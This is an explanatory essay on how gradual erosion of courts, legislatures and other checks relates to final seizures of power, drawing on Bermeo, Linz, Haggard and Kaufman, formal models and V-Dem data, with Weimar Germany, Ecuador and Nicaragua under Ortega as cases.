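# Gradual erosion of democratic checks and the final seizure of power

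## What erosion and seizure of power mean

Democratic erosion is the stepwise weakening of a country's courts, legislature and other checks by people who already hold office. A seizure of power is one act, or a few within weeks, that leaves nobody able to stop the ruler. Many cases involve both. German chancellors governed largely by presidential decree from 1930, and in March 1933 the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Venezuela's government filled the country's supreme court with loyal judges more than a decade before that court tried to take over the powers of the opposition-held legislature in 2017.

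In many accounts of both countries, gradual erosion left few people in a position to refuse the final seizure of power and made attempting it low-risk for the ruler. Other writers think erosion matters less than it seems to, because some rulers have seized power without it and many who eroded democratic checks never went on to seize power fully.

### Checks and the people who staff them

A check is an institution or office that can lawfully block or undo what the executive (the president or prime minister and the ministries below them) does. Suppose a president in his last permitted term wants to stay in office. The legislature can refuse to change the term limit. If he changes it by decree, a constitutional court can strike the decree down. An election commission can refuse to put his name on the ballot or, if he runs anyway, refuse to certify a false count. If he orders troops to close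 the parliament building, the army can stay in its barracks. The army normally has no say over what a government does, and it works as a check only because officers may refuse an unlawful order. Officers who go further and remove the president have carried out a coup.

A veto player is a person or body, such as a judge or a legislature, whose consent a change requires. On a nine-member court that splits five to four against the government, each of the five is a veto player in practice, since losing any one of them to retirement, a bribe or a threat would end the majority. A government that does not want to wait for vacancies can use court packing, which means adding or replacing judges to secure a loyal majority. Adding two loyal judges to that court would give the government a six-to-five majority. A government that does wait depends on the institutional calendar, the fixed dates of elections,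 terms of office and vacancies that determine when control of a check can change.

Decree power is the authority to make binding rules without a prior vote of the legislature. Many constitutions grant it for emergencies, and legislatures can hand it over by statute, so its existence proves little. It matters more whether anyone can still annul the decrees. Coup-proofing is a ruler's effort to make it harder for his own armed forces to remove him, for example by promoting loyal officers or setting up rival armed units. Polarization, the division of a country into hostile political camps, is more a condition of the public than a technique. It raises what each side thinks it would lose if the other governed, so a legislator who would otherwise stand up to his party's leader may decide that the leader is still better than the other side.

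### Four paths to unchecked rule

Many later writers have adopted the distinctions Bermeo (2016) drew in *On Democratic Backsliding*. In a coup, soldiers or other state elites try illegally to oust the sitting executive. The Thai army's removal of Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006 is a clear example of a military coup. Some earlier scholars counted only the armed forces as possible perpetrators, while Powell and Thyne (2011) count any elite within the state apparatus. The coup data that Powell publishes count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

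A self-coup is just as quick, but the leader already holds office and unlawfully seizes extra power. Bermeo calls it an executive coup and defines it narrowly as a freely elected chief executive suspending the constitution outright and gathering power "in one swift sweep". Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) uses a wider definition that includes any sitting national leader, elected or not, and finds 147 cases between 1950 and 2022.

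Executive aggrandizement, again Bermeo's term, is erosion by an elected executive who stays in office and weakens checks one at a time through legal changes. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change is either put to some sort of vote or lawfully decreed by a freely elected official, which lets the leader claim a mandate for it. One of her examples is Rafael Correa, elected president of Ecuador in 2006. He remarked that he and his supporters "had won the elections, but not power", and he set out to gain that power. In 2007, 82% of voters backed his proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution, and 64% approved the result a year later. He changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. By 2013 his party held 73% of the legislature, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish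 presidential term limits.

Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, count a case as democratic erosion only if there is clear decline in at least two of three things: how competitive elections are, how widely people can take part, and how far officials have to answer for what they do. They worry that too low a bar would include any dispute over district boundaries.

In the compound path, gradual erosion comes first and a sudden, decisive step follows. The person who takes that step need not be the one who did most of the eroding, as in Germany. Erosion can also provoke a coup against the ruler responsible for it, which is one reading of Thailand in 2006. That is a different sequence, because the soldiers end up with the power.

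No standard list exists of cases in which gradual erosion was followed by a seizure of power, partly because researchers classify them differently. Goldsmith separates self-coups from incremental takeovers, so a ruler who erodes democratic checks for ten years and then closes the legislature appears in his data for the closing. *Incumbent takeovers* groups all expansions of power by sitting leaders together. It covers 495 events under 279 leaders from 1918 to 2019 and estimates when each began and how long it lasted. The same ruler would appear there as one long spell. Finding out whether the erosion helped the seizure requires information about both the long spell and the closing, which neither kind of count provides alone.

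### Telling a decisive step from one more small one

A decisive step is a single act, or a few within weeks, that removes the remaining effective checks on a ruler. Whether an act qualifies depends on how fast it happened, how many checks it removed, and whether ordinary means, such as the next election, a court ruling or a vote in the legislature, could still undo it. A law that adds two seats to a court may pass in an afternoon, but it leaves the legislature and elections intact, and a later majority can repeal it. A decree that closes the legislature, dismisses the judges and suspends the constitution leaves no one with the lawful authority to repeal it.

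Counting the checks an act removes can mislead when erosion has already gone far. If the government controls the courts and the election commission, cancelling one election may be enough to seize power, and the act looks minor because so little was left to remove. But if any act after long erosion counts as decisive, however small, then the claim that erosion makes the last step easier is true by definition, and no case could disprove it. To avoid this, a historian has to establish which check still worked, and who could have refused, before looking at how easily it fell.

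Ecuador under Correa shows how the line between gradual erosion and seizure of power can be disputed. The constitutional assembly forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions. The speed of this change and the closing of Congress resembled a self-coup. But voters had approved the assembly by a huge margin, and the new constitution brought back an elected legislature within a couple of years. Bermeo classifies the case as aggrandizement. That seems right to the extent that elections could still have undone the result, though Correa's changes to the electoral rules made this harder. Someone who gives more weight to the closing of Congress could reasonably disagree.

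Goldsmith's definition requires the power grab to be illegal, but a ruler who has packed the constitutional court can have his own judges approve it. Earlier erosion can therefore change how a researcher classifies the final move, whether or not it made the move easier. Borderline cases are common, and besides his 147 events Goldsmith lists another 90 incidents that met only some of the criteria.

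### What the V-Dem score measures

Much of the statistical work on erosion uses data from the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores each country from 0 to 1 every year on its elections, rights and checks on the executive. The scores are based mostly on the judgement of experts on each country's politics, typically five or more for each indicator, who rate such things as whether the legislature in practice investigates wrongdoing by the executive. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 85% of these experts are academics and about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. A statistical model combines the ratings and carries their uncertainty through to the final score. Where V-Dem has data on both the law and actual practice, it relies mainly on practice,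 so a country's score can fall when its courts are captured even if the law stays the same.

Two numbers go into the index. One is V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, P below, which covers clean elections, suffrage, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The other, L, is the plain average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. Coppedge and colleagues combine them like this:

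Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The first two terms let strength in one area make up for weakness in the other. The third, which carries half the total weight, raises the score only when a country has some of both. The V-Dem researchers chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with a perfect L and a P of 0.5, roughly the threshold for a minimal electoral democracy, would score 0.5.

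A hypothetical country with P at 0.8 and all three parts of L at 0.9 scores about 0.72. If the government captures the courts and the judicial score drops to 0.3 while nothing else changes, L falls to 0.7 and the index to about 0.60. In a country where elections are already poor, with P at 0.4, the same capture lowers the index by only about 0.07. A ruler who has already spoiled the elections therefore loses fewer points for destroying a court than one who starts from a healthy democracy, so a small fall in the index during the last steps of a seizure of power need not mean a small event. The index also has a gap, because none of the three parts of L measures whether soldiers would refuse an unlawful order.

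Each score describes the situation on 31 December, so a change from one year to the next could come from one decree in March or from twelve months of smaller acts. The United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 (range 0.51 to 0.62) in 2025. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found only six larger one-year falls in any country since 2000, five from military coups and one from a self-coup in Tunisia. They classify the American fall as executive aggrandizement. If they are right, a country can fall as far in a year without a coup as some countries do with one, so the size of a fall does not by itself show that anyone took a decisive step. Nor does it show who caused the fall, since the largest one-year fall on record, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

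Nord and colleagues use a separate rule for slower declines. They record an episode when yearly changes of more than 0.01 on the Electoral Democracy Index add up to more than 0.1 over several years, and they treat smaller movements as noise. The index does not directly score courts or legislatures, so erosion that starts with the courts could continue for some time before it meets the threshold.

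Critics question how far expert ratings can support claims about erosion at all. A related problem is that different measures of democracy agree poorly on whether a country is changing. Waldner and Lust cite a review of five well-known measures in which the average correlation was about 0.85 for how democratic a country is, but 0.33 for whether it is changing. A finding about erosion that rests on a single index therefore deserves some caution.

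### Where the accounts part

Erosion may make a final seizure of power unnecessary, rather than only easier. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) attributes backsliding in sixteen cases to polarization, rulers' control of the legislature, and abuses so incremental that they divide and disorient the opposition. A ruler who succeeds this way may never need to use troops. Other researchers stress how often erosion fails. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived an incumbent's attempts to erode them with similar democracies that did not, and attributes much of the difference to serious mistakes by the incumbents who lost. Writers on artificial intelligence suggest that AI could do work for which rulers now need many willing people, and so shorten the gradual stage or replace it.

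These accounts differ on what causes the final seizure of power. If erosion makes a seizure easier, seizures should succeed more often after long erosion than without it, and should come soon after a particular check fails. If a crisis, a lost election or the threat of prosecution prompts a ruler to seize power, the earlier erosion may be only another result of the same ambition. Comparing eroded and intact democracies would then overstate the effect of erosion.

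Scholars also disagree about who can still stop a ruler. Grillo and colleagues divide formal theories of backsliding into those where voters constrain the ruler (vertical) and those where other institutions do (horizontal). Voters may remove a leader who weakens checks, or they may forgive him because polarization has made the other side look worse. The military complicates the view that erosion is what secures power, because a ruler can control every court and still depend on whether soldiers obey. If erosion is slow mainly because governments have to wait for vacancies and elections, an AI system that drafts laws faster will not make judges retire sooner. Some outcomes may also have depended on a few people, such as a judge who would not resign or a handful of legislators who would not change sides. To the extent that this is true, a general theory of erosion will explain less about why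 checks held or failed.

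## The view that erosion makes the last step cheaper

Long before political scientists began writing about backsliding, historians of interwar Europe argued that slow decline makes it easier to seize power. The German historian Karl Dietrich Bracher developed this argument for the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy until 1933. His book *Die Auflösung der Weimarer Republik* (The Dissolution of the Weimar Republic, 1955) is subtitled a study of the decay of power in democracy.

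### Loss of power, power vacuum, seizure of power

Bracher divided the republic's last years into three phases. The loss of power began in 1930, when the parties in parliament could no longer agree on a government and chancellors came to rely on the president's decrees. By 1932 there was a power vacuum, in which parliament could still vote against a chancellor but could not support one, and the president's chancellors had hardly any following in the country. The seizure of power came in 1933. *Democracy and the power vacuum* (Bracher, 1981) returned to the middle phase and the parties' role in it.

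By the time Hitler became chancellor, parliament had already given up most of the work of governing, so he did not have to take that work from it by force. This is a looser kind of erosion than a president packing a court. Much of it was a failure to govern, and the people responsible were mostly not preparing a Nazi dictatorship. If Bracher is right, an unplanned decline can still make it easy for whoever comes next to seize power.

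Beck and Jones, in *From Weimar to Hitler*, describe an older dispute about whether the republic could have survived. Some writers thought that German tradition had doomed it from the start. The British historian Robert Thomson Clark argued in 1935 that Hitler's appointment ended a chain of events, and that he would not have come to power if one of them had gone differently. Someone who thinks that erosion makes a seizure of power easier can accept most of Clark's point. Years of decline may give a once hopeless attempt an even chance of success, but the outcome would still depend on luck.

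Juan Linz, a sociologist at Yale, turned the sequence into a general model in 1978. His essay, published in Spanish as *La quiebra de las democracias* (1987), draws on about twenty regimes, mostly in interwar Europe. In his model, a democratic government first faces a problem it cannot solve. Parties that want to end the regime and not merely govern it, which Linz calls the disloyal opposition, offer themselves as the solution. The parties that support democracy quarrel over how to respond, and some are tempted to make deals with the disloyal ones. Governments become less effective, especially against street violence, and lose legitimacy. Linz describes the mood at this stage as "a widespread feeling that something has to be done". The government then loses power, and a power vacuum follows that ends in either a transfer of power or an open confrontation.

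In his chapter on the process of breakdown, Linz wrote that a democracy can survive as long as the disloyal opposition lacks an absolute majority and the loyal parties agree that the system should continue. A crisis can destroy that agreement long before the disloyal opposition wins a majority. The most important check in his model is therefore cooperation among the loyal parties, which a constitution cannot guarantee.

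Linz called his model probabilistic because each choice politicians make raises or lowers the regime's chance of survival. In his view these effects add up, and in the last stages before breakdown the chance of saving the regime may be minimal. Bonachela Mesas, who reviewed the essay in *Sobre el derrumbamiento de regímenes democráticos* when it was new, noticed that Linz gives leaders great importance at the beginning but less and less room to act as the essay goes on. That could be a flaw in a theory about leadership, but it is also what one would expect if early choices leave fewer options later.

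A leader who fills a power vacuum may rescue democracy rather than end it. Linz used the word re-equilibration for cases in which a democracy nearly collapses and then recovers, often by strengthening the executive. His example was France in 1958, when Charles de Gaulle replaced a parliamentary system that could not keep a government in office with a presidential one. Linz also asked whether a temporary "republican dictatorship" under Manuel Azaña, Spain's president, could have prevented the civil war of 1936. He answered "possibly", with many reservations. Such a rescue gives one person more power when few others can refuse him anything, so the weakness that makes it possible would also help a would-be dictator.

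There is some support for Linz's sequence. In his prologue to Linz's book, Juan Francisco Fuentes points to a table of how long governments lasted in 17 European parliamentary systems before 1929. Comparing it with the 14 states that still had democratic institutions after the crash suggests that stable government beforehand softened the effect of the economic crisis. But the social divisions that brought down governments in the 1920s could also have brought down democracies in the 1930s, even if the instability itself added little.

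Robert Dix, a political scientist who reviewed the whole project in *Democracy in Latin America*, called Linz's essay "a kind of loose model". He wanted a systematic count of which signs of breakdown had appeared, how often, and in what circumstances. He also thought the essay fitted Europe better than Latin America, where armies mattered more and fascist mass movements less.

### The argument as a calculation

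The cost argument can do without most of Linz's sociology. Suppose a leader is considering a decisive step. Let p be the chance that it succeeds, B what he gains if it does, and L what he loses if it fails, which could be his office, his freedom or his life. He acts if

p × B > (1 − p) × L

or, rearranged, if p is greater than L / (B + L). Take B = 10 and L = 5. The threshold is then 5/15, so he acts only if he has a better than one in three chance.

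Now suppose that five checks stand in his way, that any one of them can stop him, and that each has a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the others. He succeeds only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 3%. This is what happens as he removes them one at a time:

| Checks left | Chance of success | Expected result of acting |
|---|---|---|
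| 5 | 3% | −4.5 |
| 4 | 6% | −4.1 |
| 3 | 13% | −3.1 |
| 2 | 25% | −1.3 |
| 1 | 50% | +2.5 |

Each removal doubles the leader's chance of success, but the early ones add little. Going from five checks to four adds three percentage points, while going from two to one adds twenty-five. The leader therefore does nothing after the first three removals and acts after the fourth, even though it removed only one check, like the others. To an outside observer, the first removals look harmless because nothing follows them, and the seizure seems sudden. This may be the best reason to take this view seriously, since it explains how a slow process can produce a sudden event without a crisis to trigger it.

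But suppose that the loss of four other checks alarms the judges on the last one. They expect the attempt, prepare a ruling in advance and arrange protection for themselves, which raises their chance of stopping him from 50% to 70%. His chance of success falls to 30%, just under the threshold, so he waits. Any chance of stopping him above two thirds would be enough to deter him. The quality of a check can therefore matter more than the number of checks. Five weak checks that would each stop him 15% of the time leave him a 44% chance of success, so he would go ahead.

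Erosion can also change B and L. If the leader controls the prosecutors and the courts, a failed attempt is less likely to put him in prison. If L falls from 5 to 2, the threshold drops to one in six, and he would act with two checks still in place. The gain, B, can also shrink, because a ruler who has collected power for ten years already has much of what a seizure would bring him. With B at 4 and L at 5, he needs a 56% chance of success and would not act even against a single check. So erosion makes the last step easier but may also make it less worth taking, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which effect is larger.

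The inequality also leaves out any loss from waiting. A president who expects to be voted out and then stand trial has a lot to lose by waiting. If he expects to lose 2 by waiting, he will accept any gamble with an expected result better than −2, so he acts with two checks left instead of one. If he expects to lose 5, he acts against all five checks, with a 3% chance of success. In a model by Miller (2021) that Grillo and colleagues review, an incumbent with very poor electoral prospects tries to subvert democracy because he has no other way to keep office. A seizure by a desperate ruler therefore tells us little about whether erosion had made it less risky.

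### When officials watch each other

The 3% figure depends on the five checks acting independently, which is the weakest part of the example. Judges, legislators and generals pay attention to what the others do. A general is more likely to refuse an order if the supreme court has already declared it unlawful, and a legislator is less likely to vote against the leader if the court has just given in.

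Suppose the court decides first and has the usual 50% chance of stopping the leader. If it gives way, the other four checks are discouraged, and each has only a 20% chance of stopping him. His chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%, roughly seven times the figure for independent checks. If the other four copy the court, his chance is 50%, even with all five checks formally in place. Capturing the court would then give him the same result as years of removing checks one by one, so this view needs to account for which check the others follow as well as how many are gone.

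The example also assumes that one refusal is enough to stop the leader. Often it is not, since ministries can keep applying a decree after a court annuls it. If stopping him took two refusals, his chance of success against five independent checks would be 19% instead of 3%. Each official would then have to guess whether someone else will also refuse, much as soldiers do during a coup.

More vigilance does not always help either. In Miller's model, the opposition can warn the public that the incumbent is subverting democracy, and it has a motive to give false warnings because it takes office if he falls. When the public responds too readily, the opposition warns too often, and the incumbent may as well attempt a power grab because his opponents would accuse him of one anyway. An alert last check therefore may not make the ruler wait, since it deters him only if it leaves him alone when he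 is not subverting democracy.

### Formal models of gradual expansion

Judges choose whether to object, so a coin toss is a poor model of their behavior. In the general model that Grillo and colleagues use to compare theories of backsliding, the incumbent proposes a change that weakens democracy, and a restrainer, such as a court or the opposition, decides whether to oppose it. Opposing the change reduces the restrainer's utility by c. If the restrainer opposes the change, it fails with probability q, and if the restrainer does not, it passes.

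So she opposes only when q times the value she puts on stopping the change is greater than c. Suppose she values stopping it at 10 and would lose 4 by opposing. With q at 50%, the expected benefit is 5, so she opposes and the incumbent succeeds half the time. If he then adds loyal judges to her court and q falls to 30%, the expected benefit is 3, so she keeps quiet and he succeeds every time. A 20-point fall in her chance of stopping him has raised his chance of success by 50 points, because she no longer tries. This gives the cost view a mechanism that the table of independent checks lacks, and it fits Linz's remark about how little anyone can do in the last stages.

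Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) studied why a restrainer who could block an executive might let him gather power step by step. In their model, as Grillo and colleagues describe it, the executive asks to choose from a wider range of policies, and the restrainer has to answer before she knows whether there will be an emergency. She would want the same policies as the executive in an emergency, but not in normal times. If she thinks an emergency is fairly likely, she may grant him some extra authority as insurance, and the executive asks for an amount that she will accept.

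Then he asks again. Refusing the first request would have returned policy to the original status quo, but if she refuses a later one, he can still go as far as the earlier concession allows. Suppose she let him move policy up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he now wants 0.5. Refusing brings him back to 0.3 instead of 0. According to Grillo and colleagues, this shifting fallback drives the escalation.

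The model's assumptions limit how far this result supports the view that erosion makes the final seizure easier. Voters play no relevant part. The restrainer can always block a request, so the executive's power grows only with her consent. The executive never risks prison, and if she refuses, he loses only the chance to ask for more. The model supports the claim that early concessions make later ones easier to get, all within the law. Applying it to a president who sends troops to close parliament requires a further assumption, which the model does not include, that broad legal powers also make unlawful steps easier.

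An earlier model by Howell and Wolton (2018) distinguishes two ways an executive can gain power. He can change the formal rules, which takes effort but permanently widens his authority. Or he can act as if he already had the authority, which takes no effort, though the body meant to restrain him may block it. If he succeeds this second way, he gets only the policy he wanted and has to start again for the next one. If that is right, one new constitution may prepare a seizure of power better than ten years of unchallenged overreach.

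In Luo and Przeworski's (2023) model, the incumbent's advantage is the chance of staying in office against the voters' will. They assume that each act of subversion either raises that chance or leaves it unchanged. This is a reasonable simplification for studying why voters tolerate such a leader, but it is not evidence that erosion accumulates.

Grillo and colleagues avoid the word "erosion" because it suggests a process that happens by itself, whereas every theory they review has an actor pursuing a goal. Bracher's and Linz's accounts don't fit such theories well, because much of the decline they describe came from politicians who were trying to do something else and failing. The general model also includes only the incumbent, the restrainer and the electorate, leaving out the soldiers and civil servants who have to carry out the incumbent's orders.

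### What would count against the view

One case would not refute the view, whether a seizure that failed after long erosion or one that succeeded without any. In the worked example, the leader acts when the chance of success is 50%, and so fails half the time. A fair test needs many cases, and comparing success rates after long erosion with those in intact democracies can mislead, because leaders choose when to act. Those who try in an intact democracy are probably the few with some special advantage, such as an army already on their side, and they may succeed as often as leaders who spent a decade removing checks. The success rates could therefore be the same even if erosion determined who dared to try.

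The frequency of attempts is therefore more informative. If leaders of intact democracies attempted seizures as often, per year in office, as leaders who had already captured several checks, that would be strong evidence against the view. Goldsmith's list of self-coups records attempts, but a researcher would also need to count all the years in which comparable leaders made none.

Timing offers another test. If erosion makes the last step easier, more attempts to seize power should follow the fall of a check that others were watching than the fall of any other check. But timing cannot always show whether a ruler acted because the step had become easier or out of desperation, since a ruler facing defeat may pack the court and close the legislature within the same year.

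Evidence about individuals could also count against the view. Capturing a court makes a seizure of power easier only if the old judges would have resisted. If letters, minutes or their earlier rulings show that they would have gone along anyway, the ruler gained nothing from the years he spent replacing them. Accounts from a ruler's own advisers that he never expected trouble from the judges and worried only about the army would count against the view too.

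Testing Linz's broader sequence would require the count that Dix found missing, and that count would have to include democracies that survived. Street violence, quarrelling parties and unsolved problems are common. If they appeared about as often in democracies that survived a crisis as in those that collapsed, they would describe crises without explaining why some end in dictatorship.

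## The view that no last step is needed, and Nicaragua from 2009 to 2021

A ruler has little reason to risk a sudden seizure of power if a series of ordinary laws will bring him the same result. Many of the political scientists and lawyers who have written about democratic breakdown since about 2010 think that democracies now usually end this way. In their view, the small changes together are the breakdown, and there is no single day on which the ruler took full power.

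Nicaragua is a difficult case for this view. Daniel Ortega, who returned to the presidency in 2007, gained almost unlimited power through court rulings, constitutional amendments and statutes. But his government also suppressed mass protests by force in 2018 and arrested his likely opponents in 2021, and either action could count as a last step.

### Fewer coups and fewer stolen counts

The claim that democratic breakdown has become gradual rests largely on Bermeo's figures showing that sudden breakdowns have become rarer. The chance that a democracy would face a coup attempt fell to a thirty-year low after 1995, and the chance of a successful coup fell almost to zero in the early 2000s before rising slightly. Executive coups also became rarer. She lists five in the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Western election monitors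 alleged outright vote fraud less often, and a diplomat she quotes suggested that experienced manipulators rig elections before election day.

Other methods took their place. Monitors reported more harassment of opposition parties and more disqualification of their leaders, and incumbents learned to pack electoral commissions or obstruct voter registration long before polling day. Even people who carry out coups now want to look lawful. Bermeo calls a coup promissory when the plotters claim to be defending democracy and promise elections soon. Such coups made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% after.

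Bermeo sees this as a rational response to incentives. Donors began to cut aid to governments that took power illegally, and monitors made crude fraud riskier. Outsiders find it harder to punish a government for its laws, because an elected legislature passed them and foreign criticism looks like an attack on the country's sovereignty. Healthy democracies also routinely reform courts and redraw districts, so it is hard to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose. She concludes that troubled democracies now tend to "erode rather than to shatter".

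Her figures are better evidence that sudden breakdown has declined than that gradual breakdown has risen. She counts coups but gives no yearly count of executive aggrandizement, only examples from countries such as Turkey, Senegal and Sri Lanka. If coups become rarer while aggrandizement stays as common as before, aggrandizement will account for a larger share of breakdowns. Her data also stop by 2014. The steepest one-year falls in V-Dem's scores since 2000 have still come from coups and self-coups.

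### How each change prepares the next

In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman try to explain how elected leaders can erode democratic checks so far by small steps. They draw on evidence from sixteen countries, including Hungary, Turkey, Nicaragua, Zambia and the United States, and explain in detail the three causes that Haggard's later article summarizes.

The first is polarization. It makes people more willing to forgive their own side, drains support from the political centre, and gives autocratic candidates an opening. The second is control of the legislature, which Haggard and Kaufman think is probably necessary for a leader to get far, though not sufficient. A friendly legislature stops investigating the leader, approves his judges, rewrites the laws on courts and the press, and amends the constitution. Legislative oversight weakened in all of the sixteen countries except Greece. Twelve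 of them revised or amended their constitutions, and seven lifted limits on how long a leader could stay in office.

The third mechanism is the gradual pace. Courts protect the press and the opposition, a free press and opposition make elections meaningful, and elections let voters punish leaders who attack the courts, so damage to any one of these weakens the others. People also compare each change with the situation just before it, so a long series of small changes may never look alarming, and members of the opposition disagree about whether there is an emergency. In thirteen of the sixteen countries, expert scores for court independence, freedom of civil society, freedom of the press and the autonomy of the election authority all fell.

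This third mechanism is close to the argument that erosion makes a seizure of power easier, since both hold that early changes help the ruler make later ones. They differ about when he benefits. In the argument about seizing power, removing a check benefits him once he dares to act. In Haggard and Kaufman's account, every step benefits him immediately, because it brings him a loyal judge or a less critical newspaper, and he can stop whenever he has enough power.

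There are two problems with using the sixteen cases as evidence that no last step is needed. First, Haggard and Kaufman chose countries where democracy had declined, as they acknowledge, so their study cannot show whether polarization and friendly legislatures are rarer where democracy held. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, instead selected cases where leaders attempted executive aggrandizement, however far democracy fell. She found 26 attempts between 1989 and 2019, and only a minority ended in breakdown. Second, and more seriously here, Haggard and Kaufman's definition of backsliding excludes coups and self-coups, so their sample cannot show that rulers have no use for sudden seizures of power.

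The sample can show how far legal erosion goes without a coup. Eight of the sixteen countries fell below Haggard and Kaufman's threshold for democracy. Russia and Zambia did so in the year their decline began, five others within four years, and Venezuela after eight. So the slow stage can be fairly short.

It is less clear that a country can stay half eroded. Haggard and Kaufman cite a study by Scott Mainwaring and Fernando Bizzarro of 91 democracies that emerged from 1974 on. Democracy broke down in 34 of them, while only Ecuador and Poland eroded from a high level and remained democratic. On that evidence, erosion tends to end in either breakdown or recovery, so something has to push the country one way or the other, even if no single act stands out.

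### Law as the instrument

Varol (2015), a legal scholar, argues in *Stealth Authoritarianism* that pressure from democracy-promotion programmes after the Cold War made open repression riskier, so rulers switched to laws that democracies also have. They sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them, prosecute rivals for ordinary crimes, defend restrictive electoral laws as measures against fraud, and use counterterrorism surveillance powers to find material for blackmail. Loyal courts can help by approving these acts.

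Varol says that these methods entrench power when direct repression is not a viable option. They are therefore a substitute for repression, and a ruler who finds that repression is viable after all might go back to it. The theory gives no reason to expect that he would keep to the law out of habit.

The best-known name for the practice is autocratic legalism. De Sa e Silva credits the political scientist Javier Corrales with the term and Kim Lane Scheppele, who studies law and politics, with developing and spreading it. In Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the term means using an election victory together with constitutional and legal change to pursue an illiberal agenda. The harm comes from combining laws that may each have a respectable counterpart in some other democracy. Scheppele also shows leaders copying one another. Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges,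 which opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, and Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood government later proposed the same change.

She does not think law is enough forever. In Russia and Venezuela, she writes, it took "a bit more than a decade" before the pretence of constitutional government disappeared and the force behind it became visible. Other countries turned back before that point. Her account therefore allows for something like a last step, but it comes after the ruler has won most of what he wanted.

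### Nicaragua, from a party pact to a co-presidency

Ortega first governed Nicaragua in the 1980s, after the Sandinista revolution, and lost the 1990 election. Around 2000 his party, the Sandinista National Liberation Front, made a pact with a rival, the Liberal president Arnoldo Alemán, that helped him return to power. The two parties shared out seats on the Supreme Court and the electoral council, and they lowered the share of the vote needed to win the presidency in one round to 40%, or 35% with a five-point lead. In 2006 the conservative vote split and Ortega won with 38%. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, call this path elite collusion, in which politicians from different parties divide public offices among themselves.

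The constitution barred Ortega from another term both because he was the sitting president and because he had already served twice, and his party lacked the votes to amend it. In October 2009 the Sandinista judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, meeting without their Liberal colleagues, held that the ban violated his right to equal treatment. Three months later he decreed that judges and election officials whose terms had run out could stay in office until the legislature chose successors. The parties could not agree on successors, so the end of a term was no longer a chance to replace a loyal official.

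Ortega won re-election in 2011, and his party won a legislative supermajority. According to Riedl and colleagues, he then brought the courts, the legislature, the electoral institutions, the police and the army under his personal authority. In January 2014 the legislature abolished presidential term limits, extending to all candidates the exemption that judges had given Ortega. The same amendments let a candidate win with any plurality and widened the president's power to rule by decree. Ortega had little need for decrees, since his party could pass any law he wanted.

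In June 2016, five months before the presidential election, the Supreme Court took control of the main opposition party from its leader and gave it to a rival faction. When the party's deputies refused to accept the new leader, the electoral council removed 28 deputies and substitutes from the legislature. Ortega won the election easily, with his wife, Rosario Murillo, as vice-president.

Opponents who had no chance of winning an election protested instead. In April 2018 a plan to raise social security contributions and cut pensions set off protests, and the protesters soon demanded that Ortega resign. Police and armed government supporters crushed the protests over the following months, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights counted more than 300 deaths. Afterwards the government pressured the press, the Catholic Church and independent organisations.

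Late in 2020 the legislature passed three laws that closely resembled methods on Varol's list. One made people and groups with foreign funding register as foreign agents and kept them out of politics. Another made spreading false news online punishable by prison. The third, passed in December, barred from elected office anyone the state regarded as a traitor, including people who had called for foreign sanctions.

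The government used these powers the following year. In May 2021 the electoral council began cancelling the legal status of opposition parties. In June and July the police detained seven people who had hoped to run for president. Prosecutors accused the best known of them, Cristiana Chamorro, of the ordinary crime of money laundering, and accused others of undermining national sovereignty. In August the council cancelled the last significant opposition party. Official results on 7 November gave Ortega about three quarters of the vote.

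He kept changing the constitution. Amendments that took effect in early 2025 lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, made Murillo co-president, and gave the presidency the task of coordinating the legislature, the courts and the electoral authority.

### Was 2021 the decisive step?

The arrests fit the definition of a decisive step fairly well. Within about eleven weeks, the government removed every serious opposing candidate and party from an election it might otherwise have lost. This caused it little trouble at home, where judges approved the detentions and no senior election official publicly refused to cooperate. The same plan would have been much riskier in 2009, because the Liberals still had judges on the Supreme Court and Ortega's party held a minority of seats in the legislature. The case is a very clear illustration of the view that erosion makes the last step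 easier.

But a decisive step has to remove a check that still worked, and it is hard to find such a check in the spring of 2021. The courts, the legislature and the electoral council had answered to Ortega for years. A council willing to cancel parties on request would probably have announced whatever result he wanted. He had also used much the same method in 2016, when a court ruling took his opponents' party away from them before the vote. On this view, 2021 was a harsher version of 2016, and the last people outside his camp who could refuse him lost that power between 2009 and 2011.

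Haggard and Kaufman date the end of Nicaraguan democracy even earlier, coding the country as eroding from 2005 and returning to authoritarian rule in 2008, a year before the ruling on re-election. Their date comes from a threshold on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which a country can cross without any dramatic event. There was reason for a lower score that year, because the electoral council cancelled two opposition parties before local elections and the opposition rejected the results as fraudulent. If their date is right, democracy had ended before the 2009 ruling.

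The incremental reading seems the better one for offices and laws, but it does not explain why Ortega would arrest seven people and invite more foreign sanctions if the election was no threat to him. One answer is that an election can be dangerous even for a ruler who controls the count. In Venezuela in 2024, unofficial results showed a heavy defeat for the president, who then had to reject them in public. A visible defeat like that also shows soldiers and officials how little support their leader has. By arresting his rivals early, Ortega avoided having to falsify a result that everyone had seen.

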